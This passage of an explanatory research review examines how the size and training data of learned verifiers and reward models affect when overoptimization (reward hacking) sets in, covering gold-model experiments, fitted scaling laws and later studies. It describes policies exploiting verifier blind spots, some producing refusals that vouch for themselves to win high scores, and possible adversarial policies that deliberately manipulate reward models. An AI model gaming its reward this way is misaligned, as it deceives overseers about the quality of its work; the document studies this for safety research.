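# How the size and training data of learned verifiers affect the onset of overoptimization

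## What is a learned verifier, and how is the onset of overoptimization measured?

A learned verifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score candidate solutions to a task, such as a worked answer to a mathematics problem, a program, or a reply to a question. The model that writes the candidates is the generator. Language models can write many candidates with little compute, and picking the one with the highest verifier score usually gives a better result than taking the first. Developers also use verifier scores as the reward when they train a generator.

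In both uses, the verifier's score only approximates correctness, so selecting strongly for high scores favours bad solutions that the verifier overrates as well as good ones. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization and regard it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The onset is the amount of optimization at which real quality peaks. A practical question is whether a larger verifier, or one trained on more labels, delays the onset, and whether it also makes the later decline milder.

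### Training a verifier

An outcome verifier learns from labels on whole solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions per problem from it, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on those labels to predict the probability that a given solution to a problem is correct. By default, the verifier outputs a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). This version learned slowly but eventually performed better than a version that gave a single score at the end of the solution, which soon showed signs of overfitting.

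Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare final answers, but they wrongly mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

A process verifier learns from labels on individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67, so longer solutions tend to score lower even when every step has a high probability.

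Step labels can also be generated automatically. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model*, estimated them by having the generator repeatedly complete the solution from each step and measuring how often it reached the right answer. A verifier trained on these labels predicts the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, which differs slightly from whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a fairly high label if the generator often recovers from it.

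For advice, summaries or stories there is usually no answer key, so developers train preference reward models on comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model assigns each response a single number r, and training fits those numbers to people's choices through

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

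A one-point gap means A should win 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means it should win 88%. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the score has no natural zero, and a 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another.

A model judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. Some judges write a critique and derive a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls these generative reward models and contrasts them with conventional ones, which convert the internal state at the last token into one number. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges with and without written reasoning, starting from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge gives a response an integer score from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning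 judges first learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a much larger model, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that fell with the square of their error. The paper also tested judges that only pick the better of two responses. Training a generator with those took about six times as long because the judge must compare every pair of responses in a group.

"More training data" therefore means more solutions or more problems for an outcome verifier, more marked steps for a process verifier, and more comparisons for a preference reward model. There is no fixed conversion between a doubling in one unit and a doubling in another.

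Verifiers also make two kinds of error. At a given score threshold, the false positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Overoptimization comes from blind spots, kinds of wrong solution that the verifier scores above correct ones, which neither rate measures directly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a generator's ability to learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. A test of a thousand solutions will probably miss a blind spot that covers one solution in ten thousand, but a strong optimizer may still find it.

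### Three ways to optimize against a verifier

Best-of-N, the simplest method, draws N solutions from the generator, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change, so it could always have written the chosen solution on a single try, even if only rarely.

Step-level beam search uses the verifier while the solution is still being written. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a version in which the generator writes K candidate first steps, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each, which brings the pool back to K, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With K = 64 and b = 8, the search keeps eight partial solutions each round, and each gets eight continuations. A ten-step solution goes through ten rounds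 of scoring, compared with one in best-of-N. If the verifier ranks every sound partial solution below eighth in any round, the search drops them all and cannot recover them later.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the verifier scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward depends on how far its score is above the group's average. Many developers also penalize the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. Because each round builds on the last, the policy can end up writing text that the original model would almost never have produced and that is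 unlike anything in the verifier's training data.

### Proxy score, true score and the gold model

The proxy score is the number the verifier outputs, and the true score is the quantity the developer actually wanted. In mathematics, a checked final answer usually serves as the true score. For open-ended tasks, the true score is some form of human judgement, which makes overoptimization expensive to study because tracking the true score up to its peak and through its decline takes a very large number of human ratings.

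Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgments by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized hard against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they went. Gold scores cost almost nothing, so they could measure as often as they liked and vary the proxy's size, or the amount of its training data, while holding everything else constant.

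One prompt from their experiments was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (At 30,000 samples the winner was an answer about potholes, and the gold score had climbed back to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall only appears in the average over many.)

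This design has become common. Lightman and colleagues used their largest process verifier to label data for smaller ones, and Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as their gold judge.

The gold curve captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and Liu and colleagues ran into it. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies earned very high gold scores with responses that declined the task and then vouched for their own refusal. The gold curve shows no onset of overoptimization in those runs, although the output was worthless to the user. More generally, when the gold and proxy models make the same errors, the measured decline will appear too late or too small. Shared errors are likely when both models come from the same family, as in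 the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where both were GPT-3 models. The labels in those experiments also lacked the inconsistency of human labels.

### Four features of the curve

As the amount of optimization increases, the true score typically rises to a peak and then falls. A better verifier could change how much optimization it takes to reach the peak, how high the peak is, how steeply the score falls afterwards, and where it ends up. The final score determines whether heavily optimized output is still better than output with no optimization.

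The four need not change together. Compared with a weaker verifier, one with fewer errors overall but one remaining blind spot might give a higher and later peak followed by the same collapse. Another might give a peak at the same place but then level off instead of dropping. Gupta and Joshi call it a plateau when the true score stalls while the proxy score rises, and a divergence when the true score declines while the proxy score rises. They use "rebound" for runs in which exploitation of the verifier fails, retreats and later succeeds, so a stretch of the curve that looks safe can mislead.

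Many papers report accuracy at only one fixed N. Suppose that, at N = 100, a small verifier yields 60% accuracy and a large one 64%. The large verifier's peak could be higher or later, or the small verifier could already be past its peak while the large one is not, and these two measurements can't distinguish between the possibilities. Locating the onset requires measuring the true score at a series of N values that extends past the peak. If the score is still rising at the largest N tested, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the onset.

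Even a full series of measurements gives a less precise estimate of the onset than of the peak's height, because curves are flat near their peaks and the measurements are noisy. Accuracy near 50% on a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. Reusing the same problems at every N reduces the noise in comparisons, but the estimated N of a shallow peak can still vary widely.

### Samples, nats and training steps

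Experimenters measure the amount of optimization in three ways. For best-of-N, the natural measure is N, the number of samples per problem; Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, saw accuracy peak at N = 400. For reinforcement learning, the natural measure is the number of training steps. The third measure, KL divergence, applies to both methods and measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the natural logarithm of (new probability / old probability), and its unit is the nat. At one nat, the outputs are on geometric average e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as they were before.

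For best-of-N the divergence has a simple formula. Rank everything the generator might write by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of its output that ranks lower. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is then the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)), which is ln N plus (N−1) times the average of ln u. Under the best-of-N density that average is −1/N, so

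KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

| Samples N | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 400 | 4.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Beyond the first few dozen samples, the second term barely changes, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Going from 400 samples to 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, takes 150 times as many samples and adds five nats. Best-of-N therefore increases the optimization pressure on a verifier slowly. If a better verifier moved the onset from 5 nats to 8, an experimenter would need about 8,000 samples per problem just to reach the peak.

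The formula is an upper bound, though much of the literature has used it as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. If the generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier prefers 1, unlimited sampling can only raise the probability of 1 from one half to certainty. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the expression as a bound. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below one. At N = 100, every output's probability must be far below 1 in 10,000, which is normally true of long worked solutions but not of one-word answers.

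For best-of-N, the formula for the nominal KL depends only on N, not on the verifier, so either N or the nominal KL works for comparing a small verifier with a large one.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach the peak and to fall from it, and they warn against using KL to compare optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Training steps are even less suitable as a common unit, because learning rate, batch size and the number of answers per prompt all affect how far one step moves the policy.

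The unit used to measure onset changes how large an improvement looks. If the onset moves from 4 nats of KL divergence to 5, reaching it takes 2.7 times as many samples under best-of-N. Under reinforcement learning, it takes about 12% more steps if divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty. A claim that a bigger verifier "doubles" the onset therefore means little without the unit.

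Beam search complicates the measurement because the same budget can put different pressure on the verifier than it does in best-of-N. On easy problems, Snell and colleagues found that beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose to 256 generations, while best-of-N with the same verifier and budget did not. Researchers also count the budget differently. Snell and colleagues count all the beams in the pool, while Yu and colleagues count only the b completed solutions. Yu and colleagues' experiments generate eight continuations for each surviving partial solution, so a "sample size" of 32 means 256 candidates at every step.

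The proxy score, which is what the optimizer maximizes, can serve as a common measure of optimization when two methods use the same verifier. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. Proxy scores from different verifiers are harder to compare because they have different scales, and rescaling them on ordinary data doesn't guarantee that they agree far from that data, where overoptimization happens. The clearest evidence on verifier size and data therefore comes from experiments that keep the generator, problems and optimizer fixed, change only the verifier, and continue past the peak in gold score.

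## What happens to the onset when the reward model gets larger?

A larger reward model delays the onset of overoptimization and raises the peak, at least in the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, which first measured the effect. Later studies mostly find that larger reward models give better results, but few locate the onset.

### The size sweep

The proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all learned from the same 90,000 comparisons and scored the output of the same policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. (The researchers also trained two proxies below 3 million parameters, but these barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's preferences and didn't fit the trend, so the researchers left them out.)

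The researchers then optimized against each proxy using best-of-N and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps toward outputs with higher scores. They ran PPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In their setup, such a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

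To compare different reward models, every score was shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means about one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average output.

### Two fitted laws

The gold curves followed two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and let R be the average gold score. For best-of-N,

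R = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b·ln d).

The coefficient *a* sets how fast the gold score climbs at first under best-of-N, and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends downward as optimization continues. Both must be fitted separately for each method, so values of *a* from the two formulas can't be compared.

Best-of-N sampling gives a simple reason to use d, the square root of the KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence is about ln N − 1. The proxy score therefore rises roughly in proportion to d, and if the proxy were perfect, the gold score would rise with it.

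The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, d(a − b·d^γ), but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ, where a power law behaves almost like a logarithm.

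Under best-of-N, the coefficients *a* and *b* both change smoothly with reward-model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, and *b* falls as the proxy grows. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly depends on size, so the researchers could fix it at one value for every proxy and let *b* account for the whole effect of size.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Curves fitted to the first part predicted the rest well. This is better evidence than most fitted curves have, but the test was easier than the increase in N makes it look, because sixty times as many samples only raises d from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because the researchers had already seen the full curves when they chose that formula.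 They checked only that a fit to the early part of a run carried over to the later part.

### Where the peaks fall

The onset follows from each formula by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-N, R = a·d − b·d², and its slope is a − 2b·d. The peak is therefore at

d* = a/(2b), where R* = a²/(4b).

In nats, the onset is d*² = a²/(4b²). If a stays fixed, halving b doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it. (The caption on Gao and colleagues' chart of predicted maximum scores gives the expression a/(2b), which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

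The paper shows the coefficients as charts, so this example uses invented round numbers, which are easier to follow. Suppose a = 1 for two proxies, and b = 0.25 for the small one and 0.20 for the large one. The small proxy's peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The large proxy's peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The height of the peak rises by a quarter, from 1.00 to 1.25.

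| Samples N | KL (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit of the larger proxy in this example is a higher gold score at every N, although the onset also comes at nine times as many samples. A developer who switched to the large proxy and kept N at 150 would get 96% of that proxy's peak score. The other 1,250 samples per problem would add 0.05. The later onset mainly matters to someone who can't tell where the peak is and might overshoot it. At 60,000 samples, the small proxy has lost a third of its gain, and the large one has lost 7%.

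If a also rises with size, the onset moves even further. A proxy with d* above 3.2 would show no decline within 60,000 samples, so its onset could only be estimated by extrapolating the formula.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of d(a − b·ln d) is a − b·ln d − b. It reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so

d* = exp(a/b − 1), where R* = b·d*.

The height follows because a − b·ln d* equals b at the peak. Here the onset depends exponentially on a/b, so it is far more sensitive to b. In another invented case, a = 0.6 and b falls from 0.20 to 0.16, the same 20% cut as before. The onset moves from 55 nats to 245, and the peak rises from about 1.5 to 2.5. In Gao and colleagues' runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the decline would start after about twice as many steps.

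Because of the same sensitivity, a small error in b causes a large error in the predicted onset. When a/b is near 3, overestimating b by 5% makes the predicted onset about a quarter too low in KL divergence. Predicting the peak from the early part of a reinforcement learning run therefore requires a very precise estimate of b.

### Noise and unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b as two kinds of failure, using a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

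Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and that the gold score and the error both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.8 points of gold score on average. Noise of this kind therefore lowers the slope of the gold score curve (a), but it can't make the curve peak and fall.

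One explanation links b to failure outside the training distribution. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which may be true of the ordinary answers it was trained on. Strong optimization then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths adding more text stops helping or makes the answer worse. The further the output moves from familiar text, the less the proxy score reflects quality. On this account, b falls and the onset moves later as reward models get larger because larger models generalize better to unfamiliar text.

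The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the two failures. Gao and colleagues used the same proxies for both methods, yet *a* changes with size under best-of-N and stays almost constant under reinforcement learning. If *a* measured only the noise in a proxy, it should change under both. They measure noise as the gap between the slope of the proxy score and *a*, so *a* could stay constant while the noise falls. Checking that would require a good formula for the proxy score, which they couldn't find.

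### When the policy is its own reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It defines the reward of a response as

β · ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

and training raises this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and making one larger makes the other larger too. The constant β controls drift: a small β lets the policy move further from where it started.

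Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in this setting. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. At each size they tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. Their true score was the share of 256 test posts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

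For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and it reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models at the same settings. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate was less prone to decline, and under IPO it fell little or not at all. Even so, many of the 6.9-billion runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer could easily miss the onset.

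Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, and that quadratic is essentially the best-of-N formula. These fits support using d, but they don't favour either formula over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward they could predict from response length alone. Length explained much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. This fits the idea that small reward models rely on simple features that stop working under optimization pressure, for which Gao and colleagues used length as their example.

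This experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a better reward model, because a larger policy also writes better summaries to begin with and drifts less at the same β. With 256 test posts, each win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in the position of the peak mean little.

### Later tests of reward-model size

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the best-of-N size sweep with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their proxies were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model, from a separate project called AlpacaFarm, had 7 billion. Gold scores varied with proxy size much as in the original sweep. They had to flip 25% of the training labels to show this trend clearly, because with clean labels overoptimization was hard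 to see within their limit of 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. So the trend is not specific to GPT-3, but where the onset falls depends heavily on label quality as well as size.

In the researchers' reinforcement learning runs, the policy changed more slowly under the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so they doubled the training from 3,000 steps to 6,000 to see the differences at high KL divergence. If the onset is measured in training steps, a larger reward model can therefore seem to delay it partly because the policy has changed less by a given step.

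The random seed also affects overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their seed. The one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimization under best-of-N, while others with better loss did. If a study compares two sizes using one reward model at each, any difference could easily come from the seed rather than the size.

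Larger reward models still make errors that an ensemble can reduce. One of their methods scored answers by the average of five reward models, with a penalty for disagreement. At 12,500 samples with noisy labels, the answers it chose beat those chosen by a single reward model on 61% of prompts when the models had 7 million parameters, and on 74% when they had 1.3 billion. The ensemble could not have gained so much if the single large model had already been close to the gold model.

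In the most detailed recent test, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two short stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. They then used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge chooses between them. Every ten steps, they rated the policy with Elo scores, which put the results of head-to-head comparisons on a single scale.

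Some judges gave their verdict directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. With direct judges, the policy's best gold rating was 1,488 under the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 under the 8-billion judge and 1,719 under the 14-billion judge. The rating kept improving well after the judge was larger than the policy. Across their whole grid, the researchers fitted a gain of about 145 Elo at the peak for each doubling of a direct judge's size, which means winning about 70% of comparisons against the policy trained with a judge half as large. The actual gains were uneven, with 61 points from 4 to 8 billion and 170 points from 8 to 14 billion, which is less than a doubling. Results with reasoning judges were even less regular, and the policy's best rating was slightly higher under the 8-billion judge (1,507) than under the 14-billion judge (1,451).

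These results concern the height of the peak. For the three direct judges, the best rating came between steps 420 and 460 of runs that lasted about 460 steps. The onset was therefore either at the end of the run or beyond it, and the experiment gives little more than a lower bound. The results for the reasoning judges hint that the onset may shift with judge size. Under the 4-billion-parameter judge, the rating peaked around step 320 and then fell steeply while the judge's own ratings kept rising. Under the 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges, it peaked at steps 460 and 440. But each of these is a single run with noisy ratings. Late in the 4-billion run, for example, the gold rating dropped from 577 to 501 in ten steps.

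A high gold rating also may not have meant that the stories were good. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, 94% of the policy's stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold judge and the proxies came from the same model family, and the proxies were trained on the gold judge's labels, so a shared bias toward a formula could be mistaken for real progress.

Accuracy on ordinary test pairs didn't explain which judges worked well. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than direct judges at every size, yet direct judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. In one series of checkpoints from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A larger judge may well be better for optimization, but its score on a fixed test doesn't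 establish that.

The largest reward models here, and the only size sweep that uses human ratings as the true score, come from image generation. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained image reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to fine-tune image generators. Human raters then scored the images out of 100 on whether they showed what the prompts asked for. ByteDance's Seedream-3.0 scored 74.1 before fine-tuning, 74.9 after fine-tuning with the smallest reward model, and 84.8 with the largest. FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the smallest and 73.6 with the largest.

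Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that their large reward models resist hacking, because rewards continued to vary widely late in training under large reward models but settled into a narrow range under small ones. A narrow range can mean that the generator has collapsed into producing one kind of image. But the spread of rewards is at best an indirect sign of hacking, and the human ratings cover only the finished generators. The study therefore shows that larger reward models gave better final images, but not that the human score peaked later or peaked at all.

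One result does support the link between size and robustness to unfamiliar material. Accuracy on pairs from other datasets rose with every increase in reward model size, and it tracked the final image scores better than accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data did. From the 2-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the held-out pairs fell from 69% to 65%, while the Seedream score rose by 4 points.

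The clearest contrary evidence comes from a static benchmark in *HARVE* (2026), which pairs good answers with versions altered to exploit reward models. Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and size was a poor guide to which models did well. The largest, InternLM2-reward-20B, did worse in most categories of attack than several smaller models, including one with 3 billion parameters. When the only change was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in just 21% of pairs.

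These models come from different developers, who used different data and training methods, so the result doesn't contradict a trend among models that differ only in size. But a developer choosing between two published reward models learns little from their parameter counts, because differences in training can outweigh a sixfold difference in size.

### How far the trend can be extended

Most of the evidence comes from comparing only a few model sizes. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviewed how various safety problems change with model size and found that most comparisons use two to five sizes within one family. Even a recent study with the right design may treat size as a secondary question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of three sizes, up to 4 billion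 parameters, but they fitted a law for the amount of training data and only checked that it held at each size.

Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and their formulas can't simply be extrapolated to larger models. If b kept falling linearly with the logarithm of size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the predicted onset would be infinite. A reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons will still have errors, so the line has to bend at some point, but the sweep doesn't show where.

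The experiments also lack an adversarial policy, one that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, but expected that later systems might be able to and warned that the scaling laws could then break down. Their smooth curves come from policies that drift into the proxy's errors under selection or training. A policy that could identify what a reward model overrates might exploit a rare blind spot directly. The onset would then depend on whether such a blind spot exists and how easily the policy can find it. A larger reward model might have fewer blind spots, but a fall in b measured on weak policies is not evidence about those that remain.

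## What happens to the onset when the verifier is trained on more data?

More training data raises the peak and reduces overoptimization, much as a larger verifier does. There is less evidence about the onset. Experiments show how the height of the peak grows with the number of comparisons, but estimates of how far the peak moves come mostly from theory, and the theoretical estimates differ by a factor of three.

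### The first data sweep

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy at 12 million parameters, trained it on different numbers of comparisons, and optimized against each version with best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of size and data. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

The coefficients *a* and *b*, which together set the onset in the researchers' formulas, changed less regularly with data than with size, and the researchers did not fit a law to the changes with data. The sweep therefore shows the direction of the effect but not a dependable rate, such as the number of nats gained each time the data doubles.

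Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models needed about as much data as smaller ones to pass this threshold. That result contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, so the researchers warned that it might be specific to their setup. Above the threshold, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

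A reward model trained on few comparisons also gets few training updates, and either shortage could explain the threshold. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues trained some models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. The repeated passes left gold scores unchanged, while the new comparisons improved them substantially.

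Coste and colleagues ran a smaller data sweep with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and 25% of the labels flipped. They reported only the gold score after a fixed amount of optimization, so the sweep doesn't show when overoptimization began. Their ensembles still helped when each reward model had more data, so the models evidently still made errors that differed between training runs.

### Does validation loss predict robustness?

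Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or training data. If this were true, a developer could predict overoptimization from held-out loss, which is easy to measure, and then buy whichever of size and data cost less.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesises that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. It plots validation loss against the gold score of the best of 1,000 samples and describes the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis. The plot covers only N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, so it can't show where the gold score starts to fall for any of the models.

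Later work supports a looser version of the idea. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward-model accuracy, strongly predicted how well 113 reward models performed under best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same base model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) examined the decline directly by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the result of optimization was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but pairs of proxy and gold models with similar accuracy could behave very differently. The gold score hardly fell as KL divergence grew when the gold model was the one trained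 on clean labels, but it fell noticeably under nearly every proxy when the gold model had 15% of its labels flipped.

The hypothesis of Gao and colleagues assumes a fixed gold model, but Wen and colleagues changed the gold model between those two cases, so this does not quite refute it. Accuracy on a fixed test can reasonably separate good verifiers from bad ones, but it is not enough to predict where a particular curve will turn.

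### A limit on what comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues used a very simple model of selection to work out how the best attainable gold score should depend on the number of comparisons.

Imagine a large catalogue of possible responses. Each has a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Before the prompt arrives, an annotator compares M pairs of responses, with no advance knowledge of their scores or of the prompt. A policy then sees the results and the prompt, and picks a relevant response. It must stay within K nats of a starting policy that ignores quality. Its average gain over the starting policy can be at most

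σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget and the data each set an upper limit, and the smaller of the two applies. Both limits have short proofs.

For the KL ceiling, the proof uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times (score − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the scores follow the bell curve, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

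t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This explains why gold scores rise with the square root of KL divergence early in optimization.

For the data ceiling, count the responses that the annotator has looked at. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected score is just μ. Even a policy that knew the exact scores of all the compared responses could do no better than take the best relevant one. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and putting n = 1 + 2pM gives the ceiling. (The extra 1 covers prompts for which no compared response is relevant.)

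Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get close to these ceilings. Take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Then draw about e^K of the relevant ones at random and return the highest-ranked. This is best-of-N with a known ranking, and for large budgets its gain approaches

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

Here √M replaces M because ranking a response properly takes many comparisons. This roughly halves the logarithm, which reduces the gain by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in √(2M) − 1 comparisons, so its share of wins averages out the noise if M is large enough.

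### The test with 300,000 comparisons

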